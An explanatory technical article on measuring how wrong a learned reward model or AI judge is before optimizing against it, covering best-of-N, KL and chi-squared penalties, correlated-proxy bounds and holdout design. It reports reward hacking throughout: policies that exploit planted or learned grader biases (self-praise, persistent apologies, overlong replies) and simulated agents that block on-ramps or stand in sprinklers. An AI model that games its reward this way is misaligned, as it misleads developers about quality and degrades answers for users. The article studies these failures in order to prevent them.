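# Estimating how wrong a learned reward model is before optimizing against it

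## Reward models and the ways they can be wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how highly a person would rate that response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models to steer training and to pick among candidate answers. The number is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the developers want but nobody can compute directly.

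A program that learns chess finds out at the end of each game whether it won, but generated text comes with no such score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, so it has to be learned from data.

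A reward model learned from data will score some answers wrongly, and a system trained to score well tends to drift toward the answers that the reward model overrates. Developers would therefore like to know, before they start training, how wrong the reward model is and how much they can optimize against it before its scores become too unreliable to use.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual raw material is a large pile of comparisons. An annotator looks at a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. Developers then take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for response y, and adjust the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

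P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs. Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is equivalent to making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 3 has a loss of about 0.05. The same lead in the wrong direction has a loss of about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the average.

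The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write it as C(x) in *Helping or Herding?*. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons can have different constants. To address this, they add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

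Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers now use another language model to grade responses. An AI judge follows written instructions and returns a verdict or a score. A rubric grader works through a checklist written for the particular prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the response does what it should, so it always lies between 0 and 1 and has no floating constant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that AI judges and automatic checkers, like human-trained reward models, reduce a goal with many aspects to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

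Experiments support this. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern, also on medical and science questions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small Qwen judge began to write overlong replies, reaffirm needlessly and repeat earlier turns verbatim. When the researchers added a reward term based on length, other exploits appeared.

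A better grader helps but does not fully solve the problem. All of those dialogue tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was too expensive to train against. Even with a strong grader, though, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. An AI judge or a rubric grader therefore counts as a reward model when estimating error.

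### Two ways of optimizing against the score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. The base policy is the language model before it is optimized against the reward model, and the optimized policy is the language model afterwards.

The simplest method is best-of-N. Draw N responses from the base policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. No weights change, and a larger N means harder selection. The standard gauge of how far this moves the output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(optimized probability / base probability) over the responses that the optimized policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-N,

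KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 1.20 for N = 8 and 3.62 for N = 100. Researchers long treated this expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if the base policy produces just two responses, equally often, selection can at most pick the better one every time. The KL therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The expression is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that N draws hardly ever contain a repeat, which is plausible for long answers.

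Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To keep the policy from running off after the score, developers subtract a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ base policy)

Most implementations still used this KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert. In the exact solution, each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(r(x, y)/β), so a small β means hard optimization. The arbitrary constant for each prompt has no effect here or in best-of-N, because adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes neither the relative probabilities nor the ranking.

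The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not change the reward model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

### Five measures of error on one example

There are several ways to measure how wrong a reward model is, and they can rank two reward models in opposite orders. Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the base policy produces only five possible responses. Two reward models, P and Q, score these responses, with the arbitrary constant set so that scores and true rewards share a scale.

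| Response | Share of base-policy samples | True reward | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and complete | 25% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: correct but wordy | 25% | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C: correct, leaves out the timing | 25% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D: vague | 24% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| E: apologizes, gives no instructions | 1% | 0 | 9 | 0 |

P is perfect except on the rare response E. Q gets the extremes right and scrambles the middle.

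| Measure | Definition | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | share of pairs of different responses, drawn from the base policy, that the scorer ranks correctly | 97% | 52% |
| Mean squared error | average squared gap between score and true reward, over base-policy samples | 0.81 | 1.96 |
| Correlation | linear correlation of score with true reward, over base-policy samples | 0.83 | 0.61 |
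| Worst-case error | largest gap on any response | 9 | 2 |
| Regret | best available true reward minus the true reward of the top-scored response | 8 | 0 |

A developer going by accuracy, squared error or correlation would clearly choose P over Q, which ranks pairs only slightly better than chance. But fully optimizing against P returns the apology, the worst available response, while fully optimizing against Q returns the best one. The three metrics are averages that weight each response by how often the base policy produces it, while regret after full optimization depends only on the response the reward model scores highest.

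Partial optimization can still raise the true reward, up to a point. A single draw from the base policy has an average true reward of 5.71. Best-of-8 under P raises that to 7.20, because E rarely appears among eight draws. With best-of-100, E appears 63% of the time and is chosen whenever it does, so the average true reward falls to 2.93. P's average score rises throughout, from 5.80 to 7.89 to 8.63. Overoptimization is the stage where the score keeps rising while the true reward falls, and researchers have measured curves of this shape in real experiments. Weakening the KL penalty has a similar effect, raising the apology's share of the output from 8% at β = 1 to 86% at β = 0.2.

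Worst-case error identifies the right scorer here, but it also counts errors that do no harm. If Q scored E at −20 instead of 0, its worst-case error would rise to 20 while its regret stayed at zero, because no optimizer selects a response that the scorer underrates. The harm comes from overrating responses that the optimizer can reach.

### Noise, bias and unfamiliar responses

Errors also differ in their source. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias, and noise.

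Sampling noise is the random part of a reward model's error. It comes from which comparisons happened to be in the training set, from inconsistent labels, and, with an AI judge, from variation between runs. More comparisons or repeated gradings average it out. It can still do harm, because picking the highest-scoring of N responses favours those whose errors happened to be positive. Once training ends, the errors caused by the choice of training data and its labels are fixed in the reward model, and a policy can exploit them as readily as any other error.

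Systematic bias shifts the reward in the same direction every time, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. To study it in isolation, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and trained a small language model against it. The judge's score included a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature: particular words, a set format, a blessing phrase, or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Before this training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

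The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, so its size cannot explain why exploitation occurred in only six. Wang and colleagues measured how often the biased feature occurred together with good answers over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. In runs where the two occurred together more often, exploitation began sooner. Six runs are few, but they suggest that the harm from a bias depends on how easily the policy discovers it as well as on how much it raises the reward.

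Reward models can also pick up biases that nobody planted. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy trained against it began to apologize persistently and collected inflated rewards until the training run collapsed. This is a single case, but Lambert lists over-apologizing among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models.

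The apology case probably involves more than bias. A reward model may have learned to favor apologies from reasonable comparisons in which the apologetic answer was also the better one. It may then also give high scores to responses that do little except apologize, which its training data hardly contained. The comparisons do not determine the scores of such unfamiliar responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can still disagree about which response is best. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons for summarization and dialogue, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the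 time.

Optimization makes unfamiliar responses common. The optimized policy's responses differ from those on which researchers measured the error, a difference called distribution shift. Mahmoud and colleagues found that on medical answers from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of all rubric criteria, as judged by the majority of a stronger three-member panel. During training, they looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not directly with the 10.3%, which has a different denominator. With a stronger grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

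Auditing base-policy samples can't fully guard against this. If response E in the table made up one sample in a million, a test set of ten thousand samples would not include it 99 times out of 100. Accuracy, squared error, correlation and worst-case error would then all look perfect, because nobody would have measured E. Reinforcement learning could still reach it, since each update that makes apologetic answers slightly more likely also causes them to be sampled and rewarded more often.

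Huang and colleagues define a reward model's error as the average of |r(x, y) − r*(x, y)|, where r is the learned reward and r* the true reward, over the responses that the policy produces at training step t. The same reward model, unchanged, therefore has a different error at every step. Before training begins, a developer has only responses sampled from the policy at step zero and responses that testers construct by hand. To estimate the error in advance, the developer has to predict from these responses how much true reward the optimized policy will gain or lose at a given amount of optimization.

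## From error on a sample to loss after optimization

A small average error on base-policy responses can turn into a large loss if optimization makes the badly overrated ones much more common. Theoretical bounds on that loss depend on a limit to how much more common any response can become.

### How far optimization can magnify an error

Best-of-N returns one of its N draws. A response with base probability p appears among those draws with probability at most N·p, so best-of-N makes it at most N times as likely. The average error is a sum of error sizes weighted by these probabilities, so it also grows by at most a factor of N.

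Reward model P from the boiled-egg example comes close to this limit. P is wrong by 9 points on the 1% of responses that apologize and exactly right on the rest, so its average error is 0.09. Best-of-8 could raise the average error to at most 0.72, and it raises it to 0.70. For best-of-100, the limit is 9 and the actual average error is 5.7.

A response's density ratio is its probability after optimization divided by its base probability. Using density ratios to bound the error after optimization requires no knowledge of where the errors lie, but the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. If a reward model errs by 0.05 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound for best-of-N sampling covers the whole scale at N = 20. The same argument underlies quantilizers, policies that pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of base responses. Reinforcement learning has no N to cap the ratio.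 In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, with scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the ratios of two responses can differ by a factor of about 22,000.

The largest ratio is a crude summary, because most responses never come near it. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is an average instead: it is the mean of (ratio − 1)² over base-policy responses. For best-of-N, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that

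χ² ≤ (N − 1)² / (2N − 1)

This follows from ranking the base policy's responses by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N returns a response of rank u when the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, so the ratio of its probability under best-of-N to its probability under the base policy is N·u^(N−1). The ratio is N at the top and nearly zero over most of the range. At N = 100, the formula gives a χ² of 49, while the one for KL divergence gives only 3.6.

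### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward model an r-correlated proxy if its scores have a correlation r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. The definition allows any amount of disagreement on behaviour that the base policy never shows. In their terms, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 limits how far this can go:

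true gain ≥ (1/r) · [score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the optimized policy's average minus the base policy's average, in units of the standard deviation under the base policy.

To prove the theorem, we rescale the score S and the true reward Z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and define the mismatch D = S − r·Z. Under the base policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its base-policy standard deviation times √χ². The optimized policy's average of D is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). That average equals the score gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

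For a given χ², the largest gain that can be guaranteed is smaller for weakly correlated reward models, despite the factor 1/r. The score gain can't exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain can't exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That multiple is 0.63 for r = 0.9, 0.33 for r = 0.6 and 0.05 for r = 0.1.

### The bound for best-of-N

Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between scores and true rewards is the one within each prompt. Pooling responses from many prompts can make this correlation look lower or higher than it is. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which adds noise and lowers the pooled correlation. But the pooled correlation can still be high for a reward model that gives easy prompts higher scores without separating good answers from bad ones. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true rewards removes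 both problems.

Suppose that the centred scores follow a standard normal distribution on every prompt. The score gain is then the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and Theorem 5.1 gives these guarantees:

| N | Score gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.6 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | +0.17 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | +0.20 | +0.59 |
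| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | −0.04 | +0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | −0.65 | +0.66 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −3.55 | −0.10 |

For large N, √χ² grows roughly like √(N/2), while the score gain grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). For any correlation below 1, the guaranteed improvement therefore becomes negative at large enough N. Many developers would be happy with a correlation of 0.6, but it guarantees an improvement only up to N = 7. A negative value means only that the correlation alone can't rule out harm.

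In the egg example, P has a correlation of 0.83. The theorem guarantees that best-of-8 raises the true reward by at least 1.01 points, and the actual rise is 1.49. For best-of-100, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 3.05 points, and the actual loss is 2.78. So a rare response with a greatly inflated score is close to the worst case.

Q's correlation is only 0.61, but its guaranteed gain for best-of-100 is higher than P's, at +0.21 points (the actual gain is 2.29). Q gives its top score to a response that already made up a quarter of the samples, so selection makes it only four times as common, and χ² is 3. Under P the apology becomes 63 times as common, and χ² is 40. The bound ranks the two correctly at this N, unlike accuracy, squared error or correlation alone, because it also depends on how much selection changes the output distribution. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward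 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a somewhat tighter bound by optimizing against the worst true reward that fits the correlation.

### Coverage and the best achievable answer

Theorem 5.1 compares the optimized policy with the base policy. A developer may also want to know how far the optimized policy falls short of the best answers available. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this shortfall, called regret, as a function of two quantities. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error over the base policy's responses to a prompt. The other is coverage, C, which measures how readily the base policy produces good answers. C is the density ratio of a better "comparator" policy to the base policy, averaged over the comparator's responses, so a high C means poor coverage. If the comparator always gives the same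 answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the base policy. For an answer that the base policy gives once in a hundred samples, C is 100.

Poor coverage lets errors hide. An error of size e on a response with base probability 1/C adds only e²/C to the mean squared error. A measured ε² is therefore compatible with an error as large as ε·√C on that response. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can escape this. For any method and any C of at least 16, some combination of reward model and true reward has that ε² and produces a regret of at least

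¼ · √(C · ε²)

If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.05 for C = 16 and 0.125 for C = 100. More computation doesn't help, because the scores don't contain the information needed to do better.

For best-of-N they prove an upper bound. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that none of the N draws is a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from applying the earlier density-ratio argument to squared errors, and it grows with N. Choosing N to balance the two gives a regret bound proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound is proportional to ε. In the worst case, a tenfold cut in the root-mean-square error improves best-of-N's guarantee only 4.6-fold. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't beat this rate in general, though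 it can do better when no single response has a very large density ratio under the comparator.

The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to responses that score below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. This weighting is the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty. The method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and extra samples can't push its performance below the guaranteed level. But the ideal penalty strength depends on C and ε², which the developer may not know.

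### Why a KL penalty may not help

The choice between a KL and a chi-squared penalty matters most when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

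Their construction leaves the base policy almost unchanged and makes extreme scores slightly more common. Take a base policy whose responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Pick a threshold t, and raise the share of responses above it to 10/t:

| Threshold t | New share above t | Rise in average score | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
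| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The rise in score stays the same while the KL needed to produce it falls towards zero. With a light tail, the KL would not fall this way. If the share above t were e^(−t), the same change would require a KL of about 10 at every threshold in the table, because extreme scores would be much rarer to begin with.

If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change the average true reward, so nearly all of the rise in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Keeping only responses above a very high score, much as best-of-N does for large N, can fail in a similar way. If the errors are independent of the true reward and their tail is sufficiently heavier, the selected responses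 are on average no better than those of the base policy.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. Unlimited gains of this kind are also impossible when the score has a fixed range, such as a rubric grade between 0 and 1. But a fixed range doesn't guarantee that a KL penalty is enough. P's scores have a fixed range, and the apology still takes over when the penalty is weak.

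A chi-squared penalty is stronger because the policies that look harmless when measured by KL divergence have an enormous χ², as the last column of the table shows. Theorem 5.1 still requires the scores and true rewards to have finite variance. If the share above t fell only as 1/t², the variance would be infinite and the correlation would be undefined.

### Five tests of the chi-squared penalty

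Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training objective, the score minus a multiple of √χ², and compared it with KL penalties in five environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy.

In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short total commutes. The unpenalized policy learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the main road moving fast but left cars stuck on the ramps. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political downsides of some decisions. The glucose proxy weighted the cost of insulin above the patient's health. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the last environment, a grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

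The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
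| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its base policy. Both penalties prevented this, and chi-squared did slightly better in each row. The evidence that chi-squared beats KL is weaker than the evidence that some penalty is needed. For the language model, the difference is 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In the pandemic simulator, a variant that compared only the states visited, not the actions taken, did better with KL (−10.24) than with chi-squared (−10.68).

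In some environments, the choice of what the penalty compares made a larger difference. The penalties in the KL and chi-squared columns compare how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, while the standard penalty compares only their choice of action in each state. With the standard KL penalty, the glucose result was −73.4, no better than the base policy, because small changes in dosing added up to very different glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

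The table also uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found from the true reward. A developer without the true reward could use the theorem's strength of √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the score, but would need to know r.

### What the guarantees require

A small error in estimating r can change whether optimization is guaranteed to help. In the normal example, best-of-16 has a positive guaranteed gain only if r exceeds about 0.76. If a developer labels 200 responses and measures a correlation of 0.75, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.80, so the guaranteed gain could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.21. If the labels share the reward model's biases, the measured correlation will be too high, and labelling more responses won't correct it.

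Rare errors are a bigger problem than ordinary sampling noise. In the egg example, 37% of 100-response samples contain no apology. The measured correlation in those samples is 1, so the penalty term disappears and the theorem appears to guarantee the full score gain at any N.

The theorem also requires the base policy to give a positive probability to everything that the optimized policy does. Best-of-N always meets this condition because it picks among base-policy samples, but reinforcement learning may not. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward puts no constraint on responses that the base policy never produces, and Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward of such responses can be arbitrarily bad.

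A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so it technically meets the condition, but that probability can be extremely small. When Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that one reward model scored highly, the best one they found had a base probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, which is large but finite, and a χ² with more than 570 digits. For best-of-N, a developer can calculate a limit on χ² from N alone, but for reinforcement learning, no such limit is known until the policy exists.

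Even when all the conditions hold, the guaranteed gain may be zero or less for every policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where this happens even though some policy improves both the score and the true reward.

### Are typical errors milder?

All these bounds allow for the most damaging errors that fit the measurements, but there is good evidence that reward models don't usually make errors that damaging. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8192 on samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using four reward models. At that N, their error term √(N · ε²) is about 90 times the root-mean-square error, so the bound excludes nothing unless the root-mean-square error is about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the reward models raised accuracy over the base model, by 4%, 12% and 13%. The smallest, which has 1.4 billion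 parameters, lowered it by about 6%. Huang and colleagues say that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

Some of this optimism would be justified if the mismatch D had light tails. Mroueh shows that if a quantity has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, changing the policy can shift its average by at most √(2 · variance · KL). Applying this bound to D instead of Cauchy-Schwarz replaces √χ² with √(2 · KL), which grows far more slowly with N. In the normal example with r = 0.6, the guaranteed gain rises from −0.04 to +0.30 at N = 8 and from −0.65 to +0.39 at N = 16. If the scores and true rewards were jointly normal, the expected true gain would be r times the score gain, or 1.06 at N = 16.

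Kwa and colleagues tested whether the tails are light in practice, using two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Using the high-scoring text from their search 1% of the time would also raise the average score by only about 0.02, despite the KL divergence of 13. These tests measured scores rather than errors, though a light-tailed score usually implies light-tailed errors. They also covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

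Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimization raises the true reward, because errors can depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the true reward without limit. They think the independence assumption fails in practice, and they give an example in which a slight dependence breaks the result. The true reward is normally distributed, and the errors average zero at every level of true reward but occur only on responses within one standard deviation of the mean. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the top-scoring responses are from this middle range and happened to have large positive errors. The average true reward then stays within one standard deviation of the base policy's, however strongly one selects for high scores.

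The second tested model, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, also looked light-tailed, although only on random strings of tokens. The reward model that lowered accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiment is the same size and from the same project, so it is probably the same model or a closely related one. If so, light tails did not prevent overoptimization in that experiment.

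Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as N grows, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. That would make the best N easy to find, given some samples with true rewards. But their theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the bottom half of the scores and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average then falls from 0.59 at N = 1 to 0.37 at N = 3, rises to 0.71 at N = 25, and falls back to 0.37 at N = 100. The claim does hold if the true reward rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. That may be common, but a developer would have to check it.

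### Reweighting instead of bounding

With gold labels on base-policy responses, a developer can also estimate the true gain directly instead of allowing for the worst case. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that for the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective,

true gain = Cov(r*, w), where w = e^(r/β) / E[e^(r/β)]

Here r* is the true reward, r is the reward model's score, and the covariance and the average E are over base-policy responses. The weight w is the density ratio, which the reward model's scores determine. The calculation averages the gold labels, with each response counted as often as the optimized policy would produce it. It requires no training and assumes nothing about the tails except that the averages are finite.

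In their experiments, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate. But they measured the gain with the reward model's own scores, so they did not test how well the method predicts true reward from gold labels. The estimates also converged more slowly for small β, where a few high-scoring responses get most of the weight. In the egg example with β = 0.2, the optimized policy loses 4.6 points of true reward. But a sample of 100 responses again has a 37% chance of containing no apology, and a developer who drew such a sample would predict a gain of about 2.2 points.

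The formula also describes an ideal policy that training may never reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it. A trained policy may therefore favour different responses from those with the largest weights.

The worst-case bound is too loose to be useful at small β. It multiplies the base-policy error by a constant that can reach about 5 billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1. A developer can do better by scoring a very large number of base-policy responses, which takes little compute, and using the gold labels on those with the largest weights. This still doesn't measure the error on responses too rare to appear among the samples.

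## Checking scores against trusted labels

The correlation, the squared error and the reweighted gain all depend on gold labels. Developers collect these in a holdout, a set of prompts and responses that trusted labellers have judged and that was not used to train the reward model. A holdout measures error directly, without assuming how the errors are distributed. How much developers can learn from it depends on how they build it and how many labels it contains.

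### Building a holdout

The prompts should be a random sample of those the developer will optimize on. The responses should come from the base policy, because the bounds refer to its distribution. Each prompt needs several responses to compare. Pairwise preference labels are enough to measure accuracy, but estimating the correlation or the true gain requires ratings on a common scale.

The labellers should know the subject well enough to spot a wrong answer, and they shouldn't see the reward model's scores. It also helps if they aren't the people who labelled the training data, because the reward model has probably learned those people's biases.

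*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public holdout of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, which reused existing prompts. The new tasks are also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much familiar prompts had inflated the earlier scores.

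A public benchmark can't replace a developer's own holdout. The responses in RewardBench 2 came mostly from 20 models, and the researchers produced some of the wrong ones on purpose, for example by having a model answer a slightly altered question. The developer's base policy may tend to make different mistakes. Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training is a separate question.

Developers should split the data by prompt rather than by pair to keep the holdout separate from the training data. Otherwise, the reward model may be trained on two responses to a prompt and then tested on two other responses to the same prompt.

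If a developer uses a holdout to choose among reward models, the winner's score on it will tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 reward models are all exactly 80% accurate, and the developer picks the one that does best on 1,000 held-out pairs. If the models' errors were independent, the winner would score about 82.4% on average. Scoring the winner on a second holdout that wasn't used to choose it removes this bias.

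### When the reference is itself a model

Expert labels are expensive, so many "gold" labels come partly from models. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, two language models judged each response independently, and Malik and colleagues kept only the responses on which both agreed. This filter probably removes many labelling errors but also many of the hardest cases, and it can't catch mistakes that both judges make. Other parts of the benchmark have more reliable labels. Code checks whether a response follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand.

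*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a test of code-quality judges in which experts scored only 15 of the 54 items. A model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly agreement with a model, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

Even an accurate reference model can rank reward models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this happens when every candidate is right wherever the reference is right. Suppose the reference picks the better response in 85% of pairs. Reward model A gets all of those right and a third of the rest, for a true accuracy of 90%. Reward model B also gets those right, plus two thirds of the rest, for 95%. A agrees with the reference on 95% of pairs, the 85% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. B agrees on only 90%, because it shares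 fewer of the reference's mistakes, so it scores below A despite being more accurate.

A judge can agree with experts on most items and still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that matches the gold labels on a fraction *a* of items can misstate an average by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. If the judge matches 90% of the gold labels, a reward model that appears 85% accurate by the judge's labels could be anywhere from 75% to 95% accurate.

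In simulations, a larger gold reward model defines the true reward, so its labels are correct by definition. But these experiments measure how well one model imitates another, and the results may not carry over to human judgement. Human labels contain errors, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on them inherit those errors.

### What a given number of labels can show

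If a reward model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a reward model agrees with the trusted labels on 80% of 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 80% ± 2.5 points. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because an error in how the model interprets a question can affect its scores for every answer. With five pairs from each of 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, the 1,000 pairs carry as much information as about 455 independent ones, so the margin grows to 3.7 points.

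This formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If no failure appears among the n labels, it gives a margin of zero, as if failures were impossible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0 and 1, but this also doesn't work when there are no failures, because the log-odds are then infinite.

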